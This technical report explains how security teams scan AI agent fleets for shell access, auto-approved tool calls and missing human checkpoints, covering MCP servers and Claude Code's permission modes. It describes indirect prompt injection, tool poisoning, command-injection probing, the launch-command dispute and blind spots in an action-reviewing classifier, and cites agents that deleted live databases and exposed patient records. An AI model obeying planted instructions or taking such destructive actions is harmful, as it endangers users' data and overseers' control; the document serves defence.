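# Scanning AI agents for excessive capability: shell access, auto-approved tool calls and missing human checkpoints

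## Agents, tool servers and what makes a capability excessive

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it choose and carry out actions through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that searches a company's documents, sends an email or runs a command on a machine. Many organisations now run large numbers of agents on developers' laptops, in build systems and behind customer services. An organisation's fleet consists of these agents, the programs that run them, the servers that supply their tools and the settings that govern them.

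Security teams scan fleets of AI agents for excessive capability. An agent has excessive capability when it can do things its task does not require, or when it can act with less supervision than the possible harm warrants. Three conditions matter most. An agent may have tools that run shell commands, the typed instructions that control an operating system. Its tool calls may run without a person's approval, a setting known as auto-approval. Or it may take consequential actions with no human checkpoint, a step that holds an action until a person allows or refuses it. All three can exist in software that works as its makers intended, so looking for bugs will not find them.

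### One tool call from start to finish

Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's release post for the current version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries. The host application is the program that runs the agent, such as the coding assistant Claude Code. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host connects to each server through a separate client, a small connector that the host creates and runs inside itself.

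The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page on tool calls, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for the weather in New York. The client first sends the server a tools/list request, and the server returns a list of its tools. Each entry has a name (here get_weather), a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The weather tool accepts only a location. The list can change over time and can depend on the caller's credentials, so two agents that use the same server may have access to different tools.

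The host application sends these descriptions to the model with the user's question, and the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. No programmer decided in advance that get_weather would run at this point. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, contrast this with ordinary software libraries, where the program's own code determines which function runs and when.

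When a model calls a tool, it only produces a request, which the host application can pass on, refuse or show to the user for a decision. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the application show the arguments before sending them. Because these are only recommendations and MCP doesn't prescribe how to involve the user, host applications differ a good deal. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 of them on GitHub. One, NextChat, sends the model's request straight to the server and only logs it. Another, ChatMCP, opens a dialog box and holds the call until the user allows or cancels it.

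If the call goes ahead, the client sends the server a tools/call request with the tool's name and arguments. The server, not the model, then contacts the weather service, using its own network access and credentials. Another example in the specification is a tool called execute_sql, which takes a database query as text. Both calls have the same form, but one looks up a temperature and the other runs whatever query the model has written. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to read the description, the schema and ideally the server's code.

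The result returns to the model as text or structured data, and the model can then answer the user or call another tool. Error messages come back the same way so that the model can correct its arguments and try again. A single user question can therefore lead to a long series of calls, with the model choosing each one after reading the previous result.

### Where servers run, and under whose identity

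A tool server can run on the user's own machine or over a network. The local arrangement is called stdio, for standard input and output. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through those streams. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that the server runs under the local user's identity and inherits that user's file access and process environment. If the user can open the payroll folder, so can the server, whatever its tools are for. However, nobody can reach the server directly from another network.

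The transport rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specify that a network server receives each message as an HTTP request at a single web address. The server runs under whatever account its operator gave it and usually serves many clients, so both the caller's identity and the server's own matter. A careful design checks who is calling and then acts on other systems with that person's rights. If the server instead uses one powerful account for everyone, any caller can act with that account's powers.

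MCP also makes authenticating callers optional. In July 2026 Padilla confirmed 640 live tool servers on the public internet and tested 414. Of those tested, 91.8% had no OAuth layer, the usual web standard for granting a program limited access on someone's behalf. Some of these servers may offer only public information and need no login. The survey covers only publicly reachable servers, and an organisation's internal ones may be better or worse. Since the July 2026 version of MCP, each HTTP request must carry the tool's name in a header, so an organisation's gateway can allow or block a call to a network server without parsing its contents, but traffic between a host application and a local server does not pass through any gateway.

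The host application holds the settings that connect an agent to its servers. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of host applications keep their server list in a file, but that the file has no common name. NextChat reads mcp_config.json, while ChatMCP uses mcp_server.json on desktops and phones and the browser's local storage in its web version. An entry for a local server includes the command that starts it. Anyone taking an inventory of a fleet has to know where each host application keeps this list, and the inventory will omit any application nobody knew about, along with all its servers.

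Any of these programs can also run inside a sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, network and processes that a program can reach, whatever the agent asks for. A container or a virtual machine can provide one. A sandbox differs from a mere statement of where a program ought to work, though the two are easy to confuse. MCP's Roots feature, now deprecated, was such a statement and gave a server a list of folders. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026), a consultancy's guide, points out that Roots were advisory and did not confine a server to those folders; a real boundary has to come from the platform and from access checks on the server side. Without that boundary, a request for a file outside the listed folders can still succeed.

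### What makes a capability excessive

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes excessive agency in its list for language-model applications. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a weakness that allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output to lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The entry gives three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

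Functionality is excessive when an agent has tools or functions it doesn't need. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. An agent may also still have a tool that somebody tried out during development and never removed, or an open-ended tool where a narrow one would do, such as a shell that it uses only to write a file.

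Permissions are what a tool's credentials allow it to do on the system behind it. An agent that recommends products only needs to read one table in a database. If its tool connects with an account that can also insert, update and delete records, the account has excessive permissions, and a list of the agent's tools may not show this. OWASP also includes shared, powerful accounts in this category, such as when a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects with an identity that can open everyone's.

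An agent can have too much autonomy even if it needs to delete documents and has exactly the rights to do so, because it may delete them without asking the user to confirm. Autonomy corresponds to the second half of the earlier definition of excessive capability, which covers power that an agent can use with less supervision than the possible harm warrants. Functionality and permissions correspond to the first half.

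OWASP illustrates this with a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the extension it uses can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions. The assistant reads the email, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker, without the user doing anything. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in content it reads, such as a web page or an issue. OWASP lists a remedy for each cause. The developer could use an extension that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with a read-only scope, or require the user to review each draft and press send. Any one of these would have stopped the leak, and none involves changing the model.

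Evidence of the three causes also appears in different places. A tool list shows functionality. Permissions depend on credentials and the systems that accept them, and autonomy depends mostly on the host application's settings, although a server can add its own confirmation step. Someone who reads only the mail assistant's tool list would see the send function but not whether the login is read-only, which would make the function fail.

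In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third because practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking reflects professional opinion, and a count of incidents could give a different order.

### Capability, vulnerability and malice

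A vulnerability is a bug that makes software do something its maker did not intend. The 68 reportable flaws that Padilla found included SQL injection, in which text that a caller supplies becomes part of a database command, so the caller can run queries the tool was never meant to run. The server's maker can remove the flaw with a patch.

A tool is malicious if its maker intends it to do harm. Padilla describes tool poisoning, in which a tool's publisher writes hostile instructions into its description, knowing that the model will read the description to understand the tool. Such a tool works as its publisher intended. The right response is to remove it and find out what it has already done.

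An agent can have excessive capability even when its tools have no bugs and nobody has acted maliciously. For example, an organisation might take an agent whose only job is to answer questions about documents and connect it to a server that can also delete them. The delete function works as documented, and the same server might suit another agent whose job includes clearing out old files. The organisation can fix the problem by changing its own configuration, without a patch or anyone else's help.

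Excessive functionality can overlap with software bugs. OWASP gives the example of an extension that is meant to run one specific shell command but fails to prevent other commands from running. A vulnerability researcher would file that as a bug in input checking, while OWASP files it under excessive functionality. Both are right, because a programming error gives the agent power that its task does not need. A scan can report the capability either way, since the agent has it until someone fixes the extension.

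### Why report a capability when nothing is broken

A useful agent reads text that outsiders can influence, such as incoming mail, web pages, issues that strangers open on a public code project, and results that a tool fetches from elsewhere. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, because both reach the model as text in the same context. An organisation therefore has to assume that its agent will sometimes follow instructions in text it should have treated as data, and the agent's permissions limit the harm it can then do. The organisation cannot control what strangers write, and usually cannot control how the model was trained, but it can set those permissions, for example by deciding whether a mail assistant can send mail.

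Most of the doubt concerns the claim about models. Padilla supports it by pointing out that agents read tool descriptions and the contents of resources as trusted context before they write the arguments for a call. This shows how planted text can influence an action, but not how often it does. Practitioners still rank prompt injection first among the risks on OWASP's list, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that recorded incidents are limited, so the concern may be greater than the evidence supports.

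The argument holds even if the failure rate is small. Suppose a model ignores planted instructions 999 times out of 1,000. Someone who sends a thousand emails containing such instructions can expect about one to work, and in the mail assistant's case one is enough to leak an inbox. If the failure rate were lower, an attacker would have to send more emails, but a successful one could do the same damage.

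The argument also holds without an attacker. An agent that reads only text from its own user faces little risk from injection, but it can still misread a request, and OWASP counts ordinary model error among the triggers of excessive agency. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, cites production agents that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and notes that this was possible because the agents had tools for irreversible actions.

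This reasoning gives an upper limit on harm but not the probability of it. A finding is one reported result of a scan, with its evidence, severity and remedy. The finding that an agent could delete the customer database stays true even if the agent never comes close to doing so. This is a weakness for anyone deciding what to fix first, because an upper limit alone makes every powerful agent look alarming, including those that are powerful for good reason.

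### The coding agent that needs a shell

A coding agent, for example, has to change a program and check that the change works, which involves building the program, running the tests and installing packages. It therefore needs to be shell-capable, meaning that its input can determine which command or program runs on a machine. If a scanner reports this as excessive, the team learns only that its agent can do what its job requires, and will soon stop reading the reports.

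The objection is right about functionality. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools such as a shell "where possible" and to build a narrow tool instead, such as one that only writes files. This is good advice for an agent with a narrow job, but a coding agent would need a separate tool for every compiler, test runner and package manager its project uses, and in many projects the list would never be complete.

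Even when an agent needs a shell, however, its permissions and autonomy may be excessive. Suppose two coding agents have the same task and identical shell tools. One works on a copy of the code in a disposable container, with no production credentials and with network access only to a package registry. The other works on a developer's laptop under the developer's own identity, with access to the keys for the company's cloud account. If the first agent runs a destructive command, someone can restart the container, but the same mistake by the second could damage anything the developer could have damaged. Only the second agent has more power than its task needs, and that excess comes from the developer's identity and the cloud keys, not from the shell itself.

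A shell would be excessive for the mail assistant even inside a good sandbox, because its task doesn't require one, though the sandbox would make the problem much less urgent. Excess therefore depends both on which capabilities the agent needs for its task and on how far a misused capability could reach within its containment.

A sandbox restricts files, network and processes on the machine where the program runs, but not the authority an agent holds elsewhere. For example, if the agent has a token that lets it publish code to the company's main repository, and the network rules allow the connection, it can publish bad code from inside the sandbox as easily as from outside.

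Whether a shell or a delete function is excessive depends on what the agent is for. Tool lists and settings files record what an agent is connected to but seldom record its purpose, so somebody has to supply that information. This makes scanning harder than matching tool names against a list of dangerous ones.

### How much power to act agents are getting

The best available measurement of the tools themselves comes from Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, who collected 177,436 published MCP tools from 19,388 servers on GitHub and on Smithery, a public registry. The tools date from November 2024 to February 2026. Stein used a language model to sort them by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Fourteen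 human experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

Over those sixteen months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The effects of these tools are also the hardest to predict from their descriptions.

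"Usage" in this study means a share of package downloads. Stein could match download records to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and a download shows that someone installed a server but not that an agent ever called one of its tools. The count leaves out servers that run remotely and copies that companies keep in private mirrors, and Stein warns that it may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so each installation of a popular browser server with twenty action tools adds twenty to the action count. Downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, so the starting figure of 27% describes a very small number of early adopters.

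Action tools, which can change something, account for 65% of downloads but only 36% of published tools. About half of published tools are perception tools, which read data. Downloads are probably the better guide for a security team, since a tool poses no risk if nobody installs it, but they don't show what share of agents' actual calls change anything.

In OWASP's terms, the study covers functionality but provides little information about permissions or autonomy. An action tool is not excessive just because it can act, and the data don't show which credentials it runs with or whether it is sandboxed. Stein states explicitly that an agent's degree of autonomy depends on how someone has configured it, not on which tools it has. No public registry records that configuration, which is stored in each host application's settings on the organisation's own machines.

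## Tool servers that can run shell commands

Stein's download counts put a tool that edits one calendar entry in the same class as a tool that runs any command, because both change something. But the calendar tool can do only what its developer wrote, while a command tool can do anything the operating system allows its account to do, such as reading files, deleting them, installing software or copying data to another machine. If an agent has a command tool, the rest of its tool list doesn't show the limits of what it can do.

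As defined earlier, a tool is shell-capable if an agent's input can determine which command or program runs on a machine. Input covers the arguments of a call and any file the agent writes that something else later runs. Picking from a closed list doesn't count as determining the command. For example, if a tool accepts only the words "build", "test" and "lint", and its developer fixed the command behind each, the agent can run only those three commands and the tool isn't shell-capable. It would be shell-capable if it took free text and made it part of the command.

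### Four routes to a command

The most obvious case is a server that openly lists a tool for running commands. In the survey of public tool servers described earlier, Padilla found tools with names such as bash_execute and run_command. A reviewer reading the tool list will recognise these at once.

Many servers have a tool that runs Python or Node code. Such a tool can also run shell commands, which is less obvious because its description may mention only calculation or data analysis. The standard libraries of both languages can start other programs (through subprocess in Python and child_process in Node), so an agent that can run ordinary Python can run any command its account may run, unless a sandbox around the interpreter prevents it.

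A tool can also be shell-capable by mistake, when its code passes a parameter to a command or an interpreter without checking it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes a chart-drawing server whose tool takes a chart specification as text and passes it to eval, a Python function that runs text as code. Drawing a chart doesn't require this. It is an ordinary vulnerability that the developer can patch, but until then every agent connected to the server can run Python code through the tool.

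Finally, launching a local server already runs a command on the machine. Cantina, a security firm, notes that the official Python library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) starts a process from the command and arguments in the server's configuration entry. This happens before the agent calls any tool, and even before the host application knows which tools the server has. MCP's *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server can already run arbitrary code "by virtue of being run", and that the stdio connection is not a sandbox.

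Under the definition, an agent with a local server has a shell only if the agent's input can determine the command. An agent that can write to the file holding the server list meets this condition, at least once the host application next reads the file. If only an administrator can edit the file, the launch command reflects the administrator's decision to trust a program, and a scan should record it as that. The code that the command starts can still change without an edit to the file. Many entries use npx, a program that downloads and runs packages, and Li and Gao note that npx fetches the newest version at each start if the entry asks for the latest one.

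### A database, a build runner and a browser

The execute_sql tool from the MCP specification takes a free-text database query. The database engine interprets the query without starting a program on the operating system, so the tool ordinarily isn't shell-capable. mcp-scanner, an open-source scanner for tool servers, accordingly lists raw SQL separately from code execution. However, several database engines have features that let sufficiently privileged accounts start operating-system programs. If the tool connects with such an account, it is shell-capable, even though its name and schema are the same. A reviewer therefore has to check the account's rights in the database. Even a tool that isn't shell-capable can do damage, since a query can delete the customer table.

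The build runner is harder to judge. Suppose a tool called run_tests takes no parameters and runs the same test command each time. By itself it gives the agent no choice over what runs. But the agent can probably also edit the project's files, and tests are programs, so it could write a test that does anything the account is permitted to do and then run it with run_tests. The two tools are shell-capable only in combination, so a scanner that judges tools one at a time will miss this. The answer changes if the build runner works only on code that a person has reviewed and merged, because the agent then can't get its own code run unseen.

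An agent with a browser tool constantly causes programs to run, because almost every web page contains JavaScript. The browser confines those scripts to the page and doesn't let them start other programs. It makes more sense to exclude them from the definition, even though they are literally programs, because they lack the reach that makes a shell dangerous. A browser tool that only opens pages, clicks and types is therefore not shell-capable on its own machine. It is shell-capable if the server also lets the agent run scripts outside any page, in the process that controls the browser. A browser tool can also give access to a shell on another machine. Some cloud providers have a terminal in their web console, and an agent whose browser is logged in there can type commands that run on a remote machine. This counts because the definition says "a machine".

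Tools that operate a whole desktop are easier to classify as shell access, because an agent that can click on anything can open a terminal window, even if the tool's name doesn't mention a shell.

### Matching names, descriptions and schemas

A scanner can start with the tool descriptions and input schemas that a server publishes. mcp-scanner searches them for keywords such as "execute", "shell", "eval" and "run command". In an example from its documentation, a tool named shell produces a high-severity finding titled "Code execution capability", with advice to limit execution to specific commands.

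A match shows at most that the server's developer described the tool as running commands, not that the tool works or that anyone can reach it. Some matches will be wrong, because "execute" also occurs in execute_sql and could occur in the description of an ordinary search. The misses are more worrying, because no keyword would identify the chart tool or the parameterless test runner. But the method takes little work, since it needs only the response to one tools/list request, although a local server has to be started before it can respond.

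The largest published count of exposed shell tools comes from this kind of matching. Padilla found 687 tools whose names or descriptions matched shell execution across 640 confirmed servers, and reports that callers needed no credentials to use them. Padilla did not run commands through all 687, and the study's ethical rules allowed only harmless echo-type probes, which ask a machine to repeat a piece of text.

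The 687 figure counts tools, and one server can publish many, so it doesn't show that nearly every server had a shell. Padilla doesn't give the number of servers involved, but the severity ratings allow an estimate. The paper defines "critical" servers as those with unauthenticated shell execution, and it counted 17 among 140 servers on 18 July, 41 among 464 on 21 July and 35 among 296 on 24 July. If that description is right, roughly one server in ten had an open shell, and the 687 tools were on a few dozen servers at a time, with several tools each. So many shell tools per server might also mean that the matching was too broad.

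### Following a parameter through the source code

A tool's source code can reveal commands that its description leaves out. The simplest way to find them is to search the code for functions that start programs. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) used this method in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They gathered 16,950 server listings from six online markets in the summer of 2025, then removed placeholders, inactive copies and abandoned projects, which left 8,060. They searched the code of those servers for a fixed list of sensitive functions.

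About 1,410 servers, or 17% of the total, referred to functions that run operating-system commands, such as os.system in Python or child_process.exec in JavaScript. Guo and colleagues separately found functions that evaluate code, such as eval, in 1,482 servers. They don't report how many servers appear in both groups, so adding the two figures could count some servers twice.

These are counts of servers whose code mentions a function. A server might call os.system once at start-up, with a hard-coded command, to check which version of a program is installed. The agent's input never reaches that call, so the server isn't shell-capable. Guo and colleagues didn't trace data from the tool's parameters to the function, so their method can't distinguish this server from one that runs whatever the agent sends. They note that a match does not imply exploitation.

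The filtering may also have removed some real cases, because having fewer than five source files was one sign of a low-value entry, and a working shell server can be a single short file. The totals are also inconsistent. Guo and colleagues report in one place that 4,095 servers, about half of the sample, call at least one sensitive function of any kind. In another, they put the share of servers with potentially sensitive calls at 11.2%, or about 900 servers, which is fewer than the number with operating-system commands alone. The two totals can't both describe the same measurement. The figure of 1,410 is best taken as a rough count of servers that deserve a closer look.

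A more careful method traces the dangerous function to a particular tool. Li and Gao built a program called MCPInspect to do this before anyone connects a server to a host application. It downloads the server's code and runs Semgrep, a widely used program that searches code for known risky patterns. It then parses each file into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the program, to find where the server defines its tools. If a tool's code is in another file or calls further functions, MCPInspect follows those links. Finally, it checks whether each pattern Semgrep flagged is inside a tool's code. This step removes many of the irrelevant matches that a plain search returns, such as a version check at start-up, which would normally be outside the tool's code.

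Li and Gao ran MCPInspect on servers listed in four public registries, using data they collected in June and July 2025, and it flagged 833 servers as vulnerable. That total could include flaws unrelated to shell access, because Semgrep's standard rules also cover problems such as SQL injection and passwords left in code. It is also the sum of the four registries' figures, so a server that appears in two registries may be counted twice. Guo and colleagues found that about a third of projects were listed in more than one market.

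Li and Gao checked MCPInspect's precision by reading the code of 41 servers, picked at random from the 377 it had flagged in one registry, mcp.so. They counted a report as correct if a tool parameter passed straight into the dangerous function without validation. Four reports failed this test, which gives a precision of 90%. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%.

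This is good evidence that a report from MCPInspect is worth acting on. Li and Gao didn't check a sample of the servers it passed, so its recall, the share of vulnerable servers it catches, is unknown. It is certain to miss some, because it reads only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, can't extract tools that a server registers in a loop rather than one by one, and failed to parse some files. A server with no findings may therefore still be able to run shell commands.

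Even perfect tracing can prove only that a path exists from the parameter to the command in a given version of the code. It can't establish whether the organisation runs that version, which account it runs under or which login protects it, because those depend on the installation. Source code is also often unavailable, especially for servers that another company runs.

### Probing a live server

A scanner can instead call the tool and check the response. Padilla's scanner Corvus tests for command injection by sending input to each tool and looking for a repeated marker in the output, a noticeably slower response than normal, or an error message showing that the text reached a command interpreter. Padilla limited the tests to requests that would not change the server or take its data, left out every test that could overload a server, and opened at most three connections at a time to shared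 hosting platforms.

If a harmless command runs, the scanner has proved that a caller could run a command at that moment, from that place on the network and with those credentials. The same call shows whether the server is reachable and whether it requires authentication, which source code leaves unclear. A failed probe is much weaker evidence, because the tool may have rejected the test input for being in the wrong format, or the dangerous path may need a second argument that the scanner didn't supply.

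Whether a test call is harmless depends on the tool. Using a shell to repeat a word changes nothing, but a scanner that calls every tool on a server will eventually call one that sends a message or deletes a record. An organisation scanning its own systems can avoid this by testing a copy of the server with dummy credentials, though it then learns less about the real installation.

Padilla ran the full set of tests on 414 servers, and 38 had command-injection findings. This category includes input that reaches database queries as well as operating-system commands. Padilla has not measured each test's error rate on servers with known flaws, and asks readers to treat the counts as estimates. The 68 vulnerabilities reported to maintainers are more reliable because Padilla checked each by hand. But Padilla alone designed the tests, ran them and judged the results, and nobody else has repeated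 the work.

The survey's best-known figure is that 91.8% of tested servers had no OAuth layer, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla's discussion at one point calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", though a table in the same paper counts servers without OAuth separately from those that require no credential. In the run of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools with no credential of any kind. The table has no such count for the other three runs. The true share of servers without effective protection probably lies between the two figures, because some of the fixed tokens Padilla found were predictable or empty, and anyone can use a shell behind an empty token. The 91.8% could also be too high because the 226 confirmed servers that Padilla didn't test include some that refused every request, and those may be better protected.

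Between 21 and 24 July, 193 of the 464 public servers (41.6%) disappeared. Many were probably temporary, such as previews that a hosting platform creates automatically, or servers on a developer's laptop. Only nine of the 41 servers rated critical (22%) disappeared. Padilla suggests that the most dangerous servers last longer because people depend on them for real work. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it comes from a single pair of runs and a small group of critical servers.

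Because of this turnover, a defender's list of shell-capable servers goes out of date within days. A server that disappears hasn't necessarily been fixed, since the same code can reappear at another address. None of this describes local servers, which may well be the majority. If an organisation's developers start and stop servers in the same way, a quarterly scan of its own network would miss most of them.

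### The dispute over launch commands

In April 2026 a dispute began over whether using a command to launch a local server is a flaw in MCP itself. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes how researchers at OX Security examined GPT Researcher, an application built around a research agent. The application let users add a custom local tool server by supplying a command and its arguments. The researchers found that any operating-system command entered there ran on the machine hosting the application. If the command didn't start a working tool server, the application returned an error, but only after running the command. The researchers traced this behaviour through an adapter made by LangChain, which supplies building blocks for agents, to the official MCP libraries.

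OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical and systemic vulnerability. It argues that every developer who builds on the official libraries unknowingly inherits the exposure, and that developers who are not security specialists can't be expected to each find and fix it themselves. The company wants the libraries either to accept only commands from an approved list or to start servers only from a declared manifest, a file listing in advance what may run.

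Anthropic and LangChain both replied that this was expected behaviour. According to ITPro, Anthropic told the researchers that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, and maintained that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

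The scale of the problem is uncertain. OX Security reports more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Downloads show how widely people use the libraries, and 200,000 is an upper limit, so neither figure counts the systems that an outsider could take over. The company also sells a product that detects this pattern, which gives it a reason to choose large numbers. The stronger evidence is that its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms and that the work led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, most rated critical.

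Much of the disagreement is about who supplies the command. On a laptop, the person who edits the server list usually owns the machine. The library is meant to start the program they name, and Python's own subprocess function does the same without anyone calling it a flaw. Anthropic's answer fits this case well. In a web application, the person who fills in the field may be a stranger to the machine's owner. Anthropic's answer fails there, because the "explicit user permission" comes from the stranger and not from the owner.

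It is still unclear who should fix this. The web application's developer passed strangers' input to a function that starts programs, and can stop doing so. Developers have already patched LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT, according to OX Security. This supports Anthropic's view that the fault lies in the applications. But so many separate teams made the same mistake with this function that it is probably too easy to misuse. A safer default in the library would protect users of unpatched applications.

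Anthropic's reply relied on a permission step, but OX Security reports a case where that step was absent even on a laptop. It says that in the coding tool Windsurf, planted instructions could lead to a command running on the user's machine without any action by the user. According to OX Security, Windsurf was the only coding tool it examined where this was possible, while Cursor, Claude Code and others needed some action from the user.

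The proposed remedies have limits. A list of approved launch commands would help less than it seems to, because ordinary launchers such as npx exist to run other code, and OX Security's own catalogue includes a product whose approved list failed. A manifest would be stricter but would probably hinder developers who want to run a server they have just written. The Model Context Protocol project instead requires host applications that install local servers with one click to show the user the exact command, untruncated and with all its arguments, before running anything. This helps people at their own laptops make an informed decision if they can judge the command, but it does not protect a web application used by strangers.

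A scan doesn't have to decide whether this is a vulnerability. For each local server, it can record the launch command, who can change it, and whether text from outside the organisation can reach it. An application that builds launch commands from user input needs attention under either company's account of the problem.

### What a shell finding must state

The sample finding in mcp-scanner's documentation is that the tool named shell "can execute arbitrary code". This would be true of a shell in an empty container and of one on the server that holds the payroll, so a reader needs five more facts to distinguish the two cases.

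The finding has to state who can reach the tool. For a local server, that is normally the host application that launched it and the agents running inside that application. For a network server, it is anyone who can connect to the address, so the finding should state whether the address is open to the internet or only to one internal network. It should also name any outsiders whose text the agent reads, since they can try to influence what it runs without connecting to the server.

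The finding should include the type of authentication: none, a shared token, an API key, or OAuth. "No OAuth" is too vague, as the gap between 91.8% and 23% in Padilla's survey shows. The finding should also include whether several people or agents share one token, because a shared token doesn't identify which of them ran a command.

A command runs with the permissions of its account, so the finding should name the account and list its important permissions, including the files and credentials it can access. Developers often keep cloud keys in the environment that a local server inherits. If the account is an administrator's, almost nothing else on the machine limits the damage a command can do.

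The sandbox entry should state what enforces the boundary and list the folders, network addresses and processes that remain reachable from inside it. It should also distinguish "no sandbox" from "not checked", because a scanner that reads only the tool list can't detect a container around the server and shouldn't report that none exists.

Finally, the finding should record what limits apply to the tool's arguments and where they are checked. The tool may accept any text, only text that fits a pattern, or only a choice from a closed list, in which case it may not be shell-capable at all. A check in the server's code applies to every caller, but an instruction in the tool's description to run only safe commands restricts nothing. The host application may also have rules about which shell commands can run without approval, but these apply only to the agents it runs, not to other programs that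 connect to the same server.

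## Tool calls approved without human review

A host application's approval rules determine whether a person sees a shell command before it runs. In Manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before running most commands. Anthropic's permissions documentation gives the example of npm test, which runs a project's tests. The user can approve that one run, refuse it, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The last option saves a rule that lets Claude Code run any later command matching the pattern without asking.

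The saved rule is an auto-approval, a setting that lets a tool call run without asking a person first. A person still decides, but earlier, when they write a rule, choose a mode or leave a default in place. Someone writing a rule sees only a pattern and has to guess what it will cover months later, whereas a user answering a prompt can see the exact command and usually knows what the agent has just been doing.

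Under this definition, a tool call isn't auto-approved if the application asks and the user clicks "yes" without reading, though the effect may be the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many users read the prompts, because most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands. A scan of settings can't show this either.

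Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task and, if the user accepts it, edit files without further prompts. Those edits count as auto-approved because the user agreed to the plan but wasn't asked about each edit. Users may well give a plan more thought than an individual prompt, so approving edits this way isn't necessarily careless. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts.

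Read-only commands are the mildest case. Claude Code normally runs a built-in list of them without a prompt, including ls, which lists files, and cat, which prints their contents. These calls meet the definition, but users cannot edit the list, so a scan should describe it once for the whole fleet instead of reporting it for every agent.

The name of a setting can be misleading. Claude Code's dontAsk mode refuses every call that would otherwise cause a prompt, though its name sounds like blanket approval. Anthropic suggests it for automated build systems, where nobody is present to answer prompts.

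### From a whole session to one command

The broadest form of auto-approval is a mode that skips permission prompts for a whole session, which Claude Code calls bypassPermissions. In its page on permission modes, Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments such as containers, because it offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions. A few checks remain, including deny rules and a prompt before commands that would delete a critical folder such as the user's home directory. According to Anthropic's usage data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of them run inside a container.

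A milder mode, acceptEdits, approves file edits and a handful of file commands inside the working directory, including rm, which deletes files. An agent in this mode can therefore delete project files even if no settings file contains a rule about rm.

A wildcard can approve everything one tool or server offers. Claude Code runs shell commands through a tool called Bash, and the rule Bash(\*) approves every command. The rule mcp\_\_github\_\_\* approves every tool from the server that the user has named "github". A wildcard for a server with execute_sql gives the agent far more power than a wildcard for the weather server.

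Prefix rules approve any command that starts with specified text. Bash(git log \*) covers only git log, which shows a project's history, while Bash(git \*) covers every command in git, a version-control program. A rule can allow much more than its text suggests. Bash(python \*) approves nearly as much as Bash(\*), because Python can start any other program.

The narrowest form is a remembered approval, which a user creates by choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt. Claude Code usually saves approvals for shell commands in .claude/settings.local.json at the root of the project's repository, and they apply to all later sessions there. Approvals for editing files last only until the session ends.

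The saved rule can cover more than the command the user saw. In Anthropic's example, the user sees `npm test`, but the rule covers `npm test` followed by anything. The tests can also change, as in the build-runner example, so a single click can approve code that nobody has seen.

### When a model reviews the call

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run. This meets the definition of auto-approval because no person is asked about the call. But the classifier checks each call's actual arguments, which a person who saved a rule in advance could not do. A scan should therefore record classifier review separately from human review and blanket approval. This category is already large because, since version 2.1.283, auto mode has been the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

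Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to block an agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without consulting the classifier. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier unless a rule already allows or blocks them. The classifier's first stage is fast, gives only a yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

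The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Instructions planted in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decisions. But the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

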